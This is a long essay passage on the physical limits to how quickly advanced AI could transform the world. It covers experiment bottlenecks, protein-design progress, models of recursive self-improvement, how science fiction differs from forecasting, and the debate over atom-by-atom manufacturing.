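The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the claim that its progress has strict speed limits. The speed of adoption matters less for remaking matter than for medicine, because a hospital can refuse a new system for years, whereas a superintelligence that already controlled mines and factories would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. It would first have to get control of them, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor think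 people have the most influence at that stage. Its factories would also need time to work.

### Amodei's five limits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, doesn't expect powerful AI to transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can order materials and direct laboratory equipment.

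Amodei borrows from economics the question of how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a science short of data may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could limit what extra intelligence achieves, and expects most of them to weaken with time.

| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
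|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | Building a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies that attract one another can move chaotically | Tools that isolate one effect, though chaos remains |
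| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, habits, the behaviour of governments | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Chaos is hard to overcome because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends a forecast by only one week. Most of the other limits are less rigid. A biologist who has to wait a year for an animal experiment can't shorten it, but might spend the year developing a faster kind of experiment. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold intelligence back at first, but gradually less as it is used to find ways around them.

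He estimates that powerful AI could increase the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

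Amodei thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue them side by side. The rate of discovery could then rise tenfold without each project finishing ten times sooner. Laboratories would need many more benches, microscopes and animals, but not much more time.

This also explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one, even though the second would be no faster on average. A single year would leave no time for failed attempts, and he thinks some experiments need a minimum number of repetitions that no amount of logic can remove. Over ten years, a civilization could get through those repetitions and run a huge number of projects at once.

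Working in parallel would help someone trying to take a planet apart less than it would help a biologist, because independent discoveries can proceed at the same time, but a long chain of machines, each needed to build the next, has to be built in order. Amodei doesn't discuss dismantling planets, and he places even the copying of a human mind into software outside his 5-to-10-year window.

### Three replies to the sceptics

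Other critics think Amodei concedes too much. A participant in LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks he describes. That is a fair objection to any claim that a limit is permanent, but it doesn't identify a way around a particular limit. There are three general ways to reduce the time experiments take.

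Researchers can predict some results instead of measuring them. Aircraft designers, for example, use computer models of airflow to rule out most shapes before building any to test in a wind tunnel. The models work because engineers know the laws of airflow and have checked the models against many real wings. Researchers can't run reliable simulations where nobody knows the laws.

They can also run many experiments at the same time. A chemist with a thousand reactors can test a thousand recipes in the time one recipe takes. This works well if the recipes are known in advance, but not if each recipe depends on the result of the one before.

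They can also choose better experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 components is faulty, and that a test on any group of them shows whether the faulty one is in it. Testing components one at a time takes 512 tests on average. An engineer who halves the group of suspects each time needs only ten tests, but has to do them in order because each result determines the next group. The engineer could instead number the components in binary, using ten digits for each, and make ten groups. The first group holds every component whose first digit is 1, the second every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the faulty component's number, and all ten tests can run at once because no group depends on another test's result.

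The method depends on knowing that there is exactly one fault and that the test never errs. Researchers can rarely be certain of such things, so the saving may be smaller outside a puzzle. The best evidence so far on how much of it remains comes from proteins.

### What happened with proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from the sequence of amino acids. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is less than the width of a carbon atom and about a third of the next best method's error. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured.

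AlphaFold computed the position of each atom in a protein. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured and deposited in a public database since 1971. The software therefore replaced many future experiments by drawing on half a century of past ones. Few sciences have such a collection, and nobody has one for machines that build to atomic specification.

Researchers still have to check AlphaFold's predictions. In 2023 the structural biologist Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with X-ray measurements and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the highest-confidence predictions. They concluded that predictions "accelerate but do not replace" the experimental work. A predicted shape also doesn't fully show how a protein moves or what it does in a living cell.

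Designing a new protein is a harder test, because the answer isn't in any database. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, which is often the first step towards a drug. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tested between 15,000 and 100,000 designs for each target. A year later it tested 95 per target, using a method called RFdiffusion, and 19 per cent of them bound. That was roughly a hundred times the success rate of its earlier method on the same targets.

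The rates have continued to rise. DeepMind reported in 2024 that between 9 and 88 per cent of its AlphaProteo system's designs bound to each of seven targets, and that none bound to an eighth. In 2025 the developers of BindCraft, a free program, reported an average success rate of 46 per cent across 12 targets. That year the company Chai Discovery reported testing no more than 20 antibody designs against each of 52 targets and finding at least one that bound for half of the targets. These groups chose different targets and counted success differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But those differences are too small to explain the fall from at least 15,000 attempts to 20 or fewer.

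One possible explanation is that the software mostly reuses patterns from proteins in its training data. An October 2025 test of another program, BoltzGen, checked this with nine targets unlike any protein that had a known structure with a binder attached. Trying 15 or fewer designs of each type per target produced strong binders for about two-thirds of the targets. This suggests the method works somewhat beyond familiar cases, though all nine targets were proteins made of the same 20 or so amino acids.

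The number of experiments needed has fallen much more than the time each one takes. Chai needed about two weeks to go from a design to a laboratory result, because somebody still has to make the protein and measure it. Binding is also only the first of many properties a drug needs. Proteins designed by software and ordered by post, which sounded fanciful in the scenario Kelly mocked, are now routine, but nobody has mixed such proteins and obtained a device that builds other devices.

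### What automated laboratories add

If experiments remain necessary, robots can at least run them day and night. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which software chose recipes for inorganic powders and robots mixed and heated them. The software then used X-ray measurements to identify the products, and could adjust recipes that failed. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. It tried about 350 recipes, between eight and nine for every success.

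The chemists Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions, which the software had mistaken for new compounds in which each kind of atom has its own position. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that an expert could analyse the X-ray data better but defended the laboratory's ability to make compounds without help. The dispute shows that making materials faster doesn't help much if the checking is unreliable.

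In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment. They connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making protein with the contents of broken-open cells. The model proposed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by about 40 per cent. The companies demonstrated this for only one protein, and people still did some of the laboratory work.

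No human team would have wanted to design 36,000 mixtures by hand, so AI increased the number of experiments here. But the project needed only six rounds, because the laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once in tiny wells. In the formula for a project's length, n is the number of rounds, so this result supports the optimists more than it would if n counted experiments. The result depended on the tests being small, cheap and quick. An engineer who wants to test launchers on Mercury can't build thousands of different ones and discard nearly all of them.

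### Physical ceilings on self-improvement

AI research is itself a series of experiments, so similar limits apply to an intelligence explosion. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines these limits in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He shows that whether growth can become infinite depends more on the time an AI system needs to produce an improved successor, which he calls the generation time, than on the size of each improvement.

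In Yudkowsky's model, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years because infinitely many generations of computers fit into that time. Ord traces a version of this model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If each generation must take some minimum time, even a very short one, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large they are.

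Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to more than any limit. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on approach zero too slowly to meet the first condition, because their sum grows without end. With those generation times, even very large improvements in each generation wouldn't bring capability to infinity in a finite time.

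He thinks there is very likely a minimum time needed to produce each new generation of AI. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the whole system. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

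Possible causes of the levelling-off include the limits of silicon chips, a shortage of training data and the limited energy of a single star. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, a more careful version of Kelly's point.

A minimum time for each generation of chips keeps speeds finite but still allows enormous growth. Suppose that Yudkowsky's doublings could never take less than three months, the time Hotz gives for making a chip. The first four doublings would take three years and nine months, and 25 more would fit into the rest of the decade. Computers would be about 540 million times faster after ten years. Anyone who argues that such growth won't happen needs a further reason, such as a limit on chip speed or a shortage of factories and power.

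Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September paper from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, modelled a limit of this kind. He first asks whether an improvement in AI leads to further improvements large enough to keep the process going. His test is

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and ends up in the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small advance grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. More money or computers can speed up research without changing R. Delay also limits how fast an advance can grow. If R is 2, it can't double faster than once per development cycle, however much research goes on.

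Burtsev then adds a limit on hardware and power, which he measures by "physical headroom". This is the computing capacity that exists when software first becomes good enough for human-level AI, divided by the capacity that such an AI needs. For illustration, he supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI and that capacity grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.25, or about 28 per cent a year. In his main example, if software were the only limit, it would take nearly 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A headroom of 8 causes no delay. His formulas imply that a headroom of 2 delays superintelligence by about four years, and that a headroom of 0.75 delays it by nearly eight years and human-level AI by about one.

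Physical limits matter most when software improves fastest. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than six months. Even with a headroom of 8, the same assumptions about computing would stretch this to about ten years. He chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, not as a forecast, and a superintelligence might need far less than 100 times the computing. His headroom covers only computers and their power supply, not the laboratory experiments Kelly had in mind or the mines and launchers a planet-sized project would need.

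### Experiments per discovery

Researchers could begin testing this disagreement now by recording how many rounds of experiment a given kind of discovery takes, how long each round lasts, and how both numbers change as AI systems improve. If Amodei is right, the total time should fall steeply, though some delay will remain. If Kelly and Hotz are right, better AI will save a lot of thinking time, but discoveries will still take about as many rounds, each about as long.

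Early figures suggest that AI can reduce the number of attempts, as the optimists expect, but that each attempt still takes a long time, as the sceptics argue. Designers of protein binders need perhaps a thousandth as many attempts as they did in 2022, but medicine hasn't sped up to match. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target and a molecule for a lung disease, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. Testing it in people had already taken longer than that by 2025, when the company published results from a 12-week placebo-controlled trial in 71 patients. Regulators will want larger trials before they approve the drug.

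Proteins were an unusually favourable case because experimenters had already measured 170,000 structures. A better test would be a field where researchers must collect data as they go, such as new battery materials or the first crude machines for placing molecules. If AI systems reduce the work there from hundreds of rounds to a handful, Hotz's boats and three-month chips would delay a superintelligence by years at most. If the number of rounds hardly changes, even a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours will spend most of its time waiting for results.

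## How these claims differ from science fiction

Novelists have supplied many of the images of what a superintelligence could do, including energy collectors around a star and planets turned into computers. They can leave out the experiments and deliveries that would slow a real superintelligence down. A reader who first met these ideas in a novel may reasonably ask why they deserve more attention in an essay.

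### A shared history

In the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), the narrator travels the galaxy as a disembodied mind and watches old, telepathic civilizations build rings of artificial worlds around their suns. They later surround every solar system with "a gauze of light traps" to catch the escaping energy, which dims the whole galaxy.

Dyson kept the light traps from *Star Maker* but not the telepathy. In a short 1960 paper in *Science*, he argued that any civilization astronomers might detect would probably be millions of years old, and that growth would have raised its energy needs to the whole output of its star. He added a reason for building the traps and a way for astronomers to look for them. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Dyson, Freeman J*, he credited an aside in *Star Maker* for the idea and thought "Stapledon sphere" would be a better name than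 "Dyson sphere".

Fiction also drew on science. Dyson's autobiographical essays influenced Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* (1985). In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), the British novelist names Sterling as one of two authors who transformed stories of interstellar adventure in the 1980s. A character in Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) wants to take apart the Moon and Mars and build shells of computers around the Sun, each running on waste heat from the shell inside it. Ellis quotes the character's speech in *morning computer making the moon compute*, including the line "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working." These shells are Matrioshka brains, which Bradbury had proposed as a serious possibility in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999).

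Stross told AFP that he drew on the Extropians mailing list, where Vinge and Hanson had argued in 1998. He believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" the same conversations for his books. If so, Stross and Kurzweil took ideas from the same group, and the resemblance between the novel and Kurzweil's forecasts is not independent support for either.

Vinge wrote both novels and forecasts. Nine of the 30 numbered sources in his 1993 essay are fiction, including two of his own stories. He uses most of them as illustrations, such as the law against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He relies more on Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983), which he cites for a picture of "the major changes happening in a matter of hours". In the story, a researcher makes some of his own white blood cells intelligent and injects them into himself, and they begin to rebuild his body. In Bear's 1985 novel version,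 the cells go on to transform most of North America. Vinge argues in the essay that progress would speed up, but his only support there for a timescale of hours is Bear's story.

### The wall across the future

Vinge thought that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the approach of the singularity. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead, as Stapledon did, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Vinge expected other artists to have the same trouble. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

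Early in his career, Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence rises when researchers link its brain to a computer. He then wanted to write about the first human to receive such an upgrade, but the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) shows the world before and after the singularity, but not the singularity itself. Its characters have devices that seal them in bubbles where time stops. Some were sealed in during the twenty-third century and came out to find the Earth empty. Fifty million years later, the survivors still disagree about whether the rest of humanity turned into something greater or died in a war or an alien attack.

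In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented a law of physics that limits where superintelligence can exist, so that the novel could include characters whom readers can understand. He divided the galaxy into zones, and neither superhuman intelligence nor faster-than-light travel is possible in the zone that contains the Earth. The superintelligences live beyond the galaxy's edge.

Stross took a third approach in *Accelerando*, where he had "to describe that which we cannot by definition understand", as the reviewer for Metroactive put it. He follows three generations of one family, who stay human enough to quarrel and sue each other while stranger minds take over the inner solar system in the background.

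The wall is weak evidence about the future. Stories need characters readers can follow, so a superhuman mind would be hard to write about even if nobody could ever build one. Poets had the same difficulty with angels, and Broderick (2012) compares what lies beyond the singularity to Rainer Maria Rilke's angels, whose embrace would destroy a human being.

### Six tests

Six questions help to separate a forecast from a story, and a good forecast from a poor one:

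1. Does the author assert that the claim is true?
2. Does the author give a date?
3. Does the author name a mechanism?
4. Does the claim stay within known physics?
5. Does the author give numbers that others can check?
6. Does the author say what would prove the claim wrong?

The table applies them to a novel and five non-fiction claims. One of the claims is a 2013 calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years.

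| | Asserted? | Dated? | Mechanism? | Known physics? | Checkable numbers? | Says what would refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accelerando* | No | 2070s, in the story | Yes | Except for its wormholes | Some | No |
| Vinge's 1993 essay | Yes | 2005 to 2030 | In outline | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Kurzweil on 2045 | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Kurzweil on filling the universe in 300 years | Yes | About 2300 | No | Only if light speed is no barrier | Yes, but they don't match | No |
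| Drexler's designs | Only that they would work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Armstrong and Sandberg on Mercury | Only that it could be done | A duration, but no date | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

Only the first question separates fiction from forecasting. Stross told Science Fiction Book Club that science-fiction writers are "not in the business of predicting the future". Ramez Naam writes novels about uploaded brains and teaches at Singularity University, but when he asks in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* whether a singularity is coming, he answers "Not anytime soon." An author can also make a forecast while promoting a novel. When *Accelerando* came out, Stross said in an interview, quoted in HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, that he took mature nanotechnology "as a given by the late 21st century".

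Stross's *Accelerando* handles the later questions surprisingly well. By the 2070s of the story, Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon are being dismantled, powered by collectors crowded around the Sun's poles. Stross correctly adds that even the Sun's whole output could not lift Jupiter's mass into orbit "in less than centuries". Pulling apart a uniform ball of Jupiter's mass and size takes about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 170 years. Jupiter is denser towards its centre, which raises the time to roughly two centuries.

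The novel breaks known physics by letting its characters converse faster than light through a network of wormholes. Kurzweil offers his 300-year claim as a forecast, but it needs a similar shortcut. He also gives no mechanism for the journey, compares a growth factor with an amount of information, and sets a deadline that nobody now alive is likely to see. The novel does at least as well as the forecast on every test except the first two.

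Vinge's essay has few numbers, but he did say that his prediction would have failed if hardware performance levelled off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He thought such a period would probably look like a golden age, and would also be the end of progress.

Kurzweil's 2045 claim gets "in part" on the last question because his date will pass but people may disagree about whether the event happened. Stross made a joke of this in *Accelerando*. When a journalist asks three space travellers when the singularity took place, one says four years ago, another says in the 2010s, and the third says it hasn't happened yet. The first then changes his answer to 1969. By contrast, a critic can find an error in Drexler's sums or the Mercury calculation, but neither gives a deadline that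 could pass and show it was wrong.

A claim that passes these tests is easier to judge but no more likely to be true. In 2009, for example, Kurzweil made the specific, dated claim that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* (the 2025 book chapter about him, not Amodei's essay of the same name) notes that this seems not to have worked out.

Some writing falls between prediction and science fiction. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a story by the Canadian novelist Schroeder (2024) about people who build a computer out of the planet Mercury. The editors added notes on the science behind it, but called the subject "outright speculation". Planners also use stories to prepare for surprises, and these can be useful even if the events in them never happen. Schroeder (2011) explains in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* that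 planners usually write roughly four contrasting scenarios, so that nobody mistakes the future everyone expects for the only possible one.

Novelists sometimes guess correctly. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a reader's commentary, finds that most of the gadgets in the novel's opening pages, which Stross wrote in 2001 and apparently set in the 2010s, now just about exist. Such successes are hard to evaluate because thousands of novels contain guesses and few people count the wrong ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Willison (2023), complained that as far as he knew no novelist had foreseen the stage just before a singularity, when millions of people talk to slightly intelligent machines at almost no cost. Stross thinks he came close in *Rule 34*, a crime novel set in 2022 in which AI without consciousness takes "an alarming role in human relationships".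 The book also has criminals holding 3D printers to ransom, which hasn't happened as far as Stross knows.

### The comparison with religion

Some critics regard the forecasts as religious belief expressed in technical terms. In a 2008 interview quoted by Canavan (2008), Stross complained that writers had turned the singularity and nanotechnology into "magic pixie dust that could do anything". He credited the novelist Ken MacLeod with calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Some American Christians expect a Rapture in which God takes the faithful up to heaven.

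Characters in *Accelerando* make the same comparison, and Su Ang answers it by pointing out that she and her companions are running as software inside a tiny starship, more than three light years from home. She asks how anyone there can dismiss the idea of a fundamental change in the human condition. Her opponent replies that he meant the singularity was nonsense, "not uploading". His distinction is also useful outside the novel, because a person can find the idea of the singularity foolish and still accept some of the technologies associated with it.

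By 2011 Stross was receiving emails from readers who thought *Accelerando* expressed his own beliefs. He summed up his answer in *Three arguments against the singularity* as "Santa Claus doesn't exist", though he admitted that he couldn't prove a singularity would never happen. He argued that superhuman AI would first require human-equivalent AI, which he thought unlikely because human intelligence evolved to help a particular kind of animal survive, and nobody wants to pay for a machine that gets bored or has its own plans. He predicted machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also expected legal limits on research that might create conscious beings with rights.

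Two readers objected to Stross's essay in the comments below it. One wrote that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template and had not shown that other kinds couldn't improve themselves. The other said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with its own aims tomorrow if they could. Both objections look stronger now that very capable AI exists without a human template and companies sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

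Stross's other two arguments are about uploading, which he expected to start a holy war, and Bostrom's suggestion that people may be living in a computer simulation. He used the phrase "high-tech religion" only for the simulation idea, which he thought nobody inside a simulation could disprove. The comparison to religion is strongest for claims like this, which fail the sixth test. None of Stross's three arguments is about planets or atoms.

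He later told AFP that believers in a wider group of ideas, including the singularity and the colonisation of space, "reinvent religion", selecting and combining technological ideas as Christianity once absorbed older beliefs. Theodore Modis, the physicist who fitted an S-curve to Kurzweil's milestones, came to a similar view. He had thought he was the first to discover the pattern, then found that "a whole cult" had grown up around it. He kept his distance because its members sounded unscientific to him, but the BBC later told him that his own papers were "too speculative".

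Vinge and Kurzweil themselves sometimes use religious language. Vinge ends his essay with Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond human comprehension, and in Kurzweil's last epoch the universe wakes up.

*Singularity watch* (2008), in the religious magazine First Things, made the more specific accusation that the forecasters choose dates near enough to give themselves hope of living forever. Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045, is an obvious target. Armstrong and the researcher Kaj Sotala tested this idea in 2012 with 95 published forecasts of human-level AI and found no tendency for the dates to fall just before the forecasters could expect to die. More than a third of the forecasts put the event 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made.

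### What an idea's origin can show

In a follow-up to his 2011 essay, Stross traced these beliefs to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who thought that humanity should use science to raise the dead. One participant in the online discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* suspected that this was only guilt by association. The discussion includes the comparison that geometers don't have to be vegetarians just because Pythagoras was one.

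Tsiolkovsky, a member of Fyodorov's own circle, is a better example. As a teenager, he studied in the Moscow library where Fyodorov worked, and Fyodorov helped him find books. Tsiolkovsky's rocket formula is correct whether or not the person using it shares Fyodorov's wish to raise the dead. Similarly, the Sun's energy output is the same whether or not Dyson got his idea from a novel.

An idea's origin affects how much weight its popularity deserves. If people accept a forecast because it promises them eternal life, or because they all read the same novels as teenagers, then the number of people who accept it is weak evidence that it is true. Their beliefs may still influence what they try to build. Whatever people's reasons for believing that a planet can be dismantled, anyone who wants to know whether it can has to check the calculation.

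### Why detail persuades

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, complained that the story of the singularity is so bold that it "pushes aside incredulity". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found a related effect in 1982. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the longer story can't be more likely than its own ending. For any two events A and B,

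P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term can't be more than 1, so adding B can never make the whole more probable. The invasion made the story feel more likely because it gave a reason for the break. Novelists often supply reasons like this. If a story has ten details, and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen applies this kind of reasoning to the singularity, giving separate probabilities to the steps of the argument. He thinks a reasonable person could give one step any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but that a figure as low as 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet has. Three steps with that range would give a combined probability between 0.001 and 0.73, which is too wide a range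 to justify confident belief or confident dismissal.

The six tests reward authors for giving dates and mechanisms, which also make a claim less likely to be true. A dated claim takes a risk, and people learn something when it fails. An author who wants to be right more often can claim only that at least one of several routes will work, as Vinge did with his four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each had a 30 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

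1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 per cent

But Vinge also says that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three always succeeded or failed together, he would in effect have two routes, and the chance would fall to 51 per cent.

The claim that Mercury could be dismantled is true if any method would work, but the prediction that solar-powered machines will dismantle it in the 2070s is true only if that particular method works, somebody chooses it, and the work finishes on time.

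## Can machines build things atom by atom?

Drexler's case for building large products with every atom in a specified place depends on chemical reactions that a laboratory can test one at a time. Few did in the decades after he published it. Since August 2025, a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has reported carrying out several of the basic steps. Its results bear on an old dispute about whether machines that build this way are possible.

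### Positioned molecules and stiff machinery

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. They can choose the ingredients, the temperature and a catalyst, but they generally can't make a reaction happen at one spot on a surface and not at an identical spot beside it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed that an assembler would carry a reactive molecule to the chosen spot and press it there until it bonded. This is mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts.

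*Engines of Creation* was a popular book with few calculations. Drexler supplied them in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Its machines are dry and rigid, with diamond-like parts that work in a vacuum. They have to be rigid because heat makes every part vibrate, and a tool that swings too far to one side may react with the wrong atom. If the machine holds the tool like a spring of stiffness kₛ, the typical sideways movement is

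σ = √(k_B T / kₛ)

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, about 300 K, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves 0.02 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. A tool a hundred times softer would move ten times as far, which is more than the distance between the atoms.

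The chance of finding the tool at least a distance r off target at any moment is

P = exp(−kₛ r² / 2k_B T)

An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has about a one in 175,000 chance of an error of 0.1 nanometres. Doubling the stiffness lowers that chance to one in 30 billion. Because stiffness affects accuracy so strongly, Drexler designed a thick, stubby arm of about four million atoms that is only 100 nanometres long.

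Drexler estimated that mechanosynthetic devices could each perform more than a million operations a second, and that a factory full of them could make a one-kilogram product in under three hours. These estimates are exploratory engineering, meaning they describe machines nobody can yet build.

The factory would build its product in stages rather than place every atom directly into it. Small machines on something like a conveyor line would make blocks a few nanometres across, and larger machines would join those blocks into bigger ones. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on Drexler's ideas, later described a simple version in which each stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. Starting with cubes a nanometre wide, thirty such stages would produce a cube about a metre wide. Larger arms move more slowly but handle fewer pieces. If the last stage takes 100 seconds and each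 earlier stage takes half as long as the next, all the joining takes less than 200 seconds.

### The argument from biology

Drexler's best evidence in 1986 was that every living cell already contains machines that build molecules to a specification. A ribosome makes proteins by reading a strand of RNA three letters at a time. For each group of three, a smaller RNA molecule with matching letters brings in one amino acid. The ribosome holds the amino acid against the end of the growing chain until they bond, then moves on to the next three letters. In bacteria it can add about 20 amino acids a second, with roughly one error in several thousand. The bacterium *E. coli*, which relies on ribosomes to make its parts, can copy itself in about 20 minutes.

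Physics therefore allows molecular machines that follow instructions, and machines that reproduce. But Drexler's proposal requires more control than a ribosome has. A ribosome controls only the order of the amino acids, and the chain then folds by itself. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes that mechanosynthesis aims to build the three-dimensional structure directly.

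The ribosome's ingredients also drift to it through water, so it depends on the random motion that Drexler's machines have to resist. It joins about 20 kinds of amino acid with one kind of bond, and no known organism makes a diamond gear. Proteins might still help people build the first crude assemblers, as Drexler suggested in 1981, and AI has since made proteins much easier to design.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

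Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could never work. He wrote that five to 15 atoms near the site of an ordinary reaction take part in it, all within a space no more than a nanometre across. A machine that controlled the reaction would need a finger for each atom, but the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. He called this the problem of "fat fingers". He called the second problem "sticky fingers", because an atom would bond to the finger that carried it and often fail to come off in the right place. Smalley thought both problems were fundamental.

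Drexler answered in open letters in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between the two men that December. He said his assemblers had no such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive group by an ordinary chemical bond and bring it to the target, while the solid around the target kept the other atoms in place. Whether the group comes off the tool depends on which bond breaks when the tool pulls away. Enzymes and ribosomes also control reactions without a finger for every atom.

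Smalley replied that the enzymes he knew worked in water, and that a water-based machine could not make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said that his factories would use dry machinery under computer control and contain no enzymes. Smalley then insisted that simple mechanical motion in a few directions could not make precise chemistry happen between two molecular objects.

Both arguments were incomplete. Smalley was wrong to tie enzymes so closely to water, since Alexander Klibanov's laboratory at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in nearly dry solvents. He also never gave a calculation to show that every possible tool must fail, which a claim of impossibility requires. Drexler could not point to a tool that anyone had made, or to a complete set of reactions for building a useful part. To help fill that gap, Merkle and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published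 computer calculations in 2008 for a set of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for building with diamond. Smalley had died in 2005, and nobody had yet tried the tools.

### Heat, surfaces and the 2006 report

The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful case in *Soft Machines* (2004), arguing that Drexler had shrunk ordinary machinery to a scale where different forces matter. Parts a few nanometres across shake constantly and tend to stick together when their surfaces touch. Cells use this random motion to deliver their ingredients, and the attraction between surfaces helps their parts assemble. Jones thought engineers would do better to learn from cells than to fight the same forces with stiff gears and bearings. He did not claim that Drexler's designs break any law of physics, and he expected some radical form of nanotechnology to arrive.

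In 2005 he listed problems that supporters of Drexler's designs needed to solve, and stiffness does little to solve any of them. Atoms at the surface of a small solid may shift into new positions, so a part might not keep its designed shape. Friction between moving parts could waste far more energy than expected. A factory that works in a perfect vacuum has to let raw materials in without admitting stray molecules that would react with its tools.

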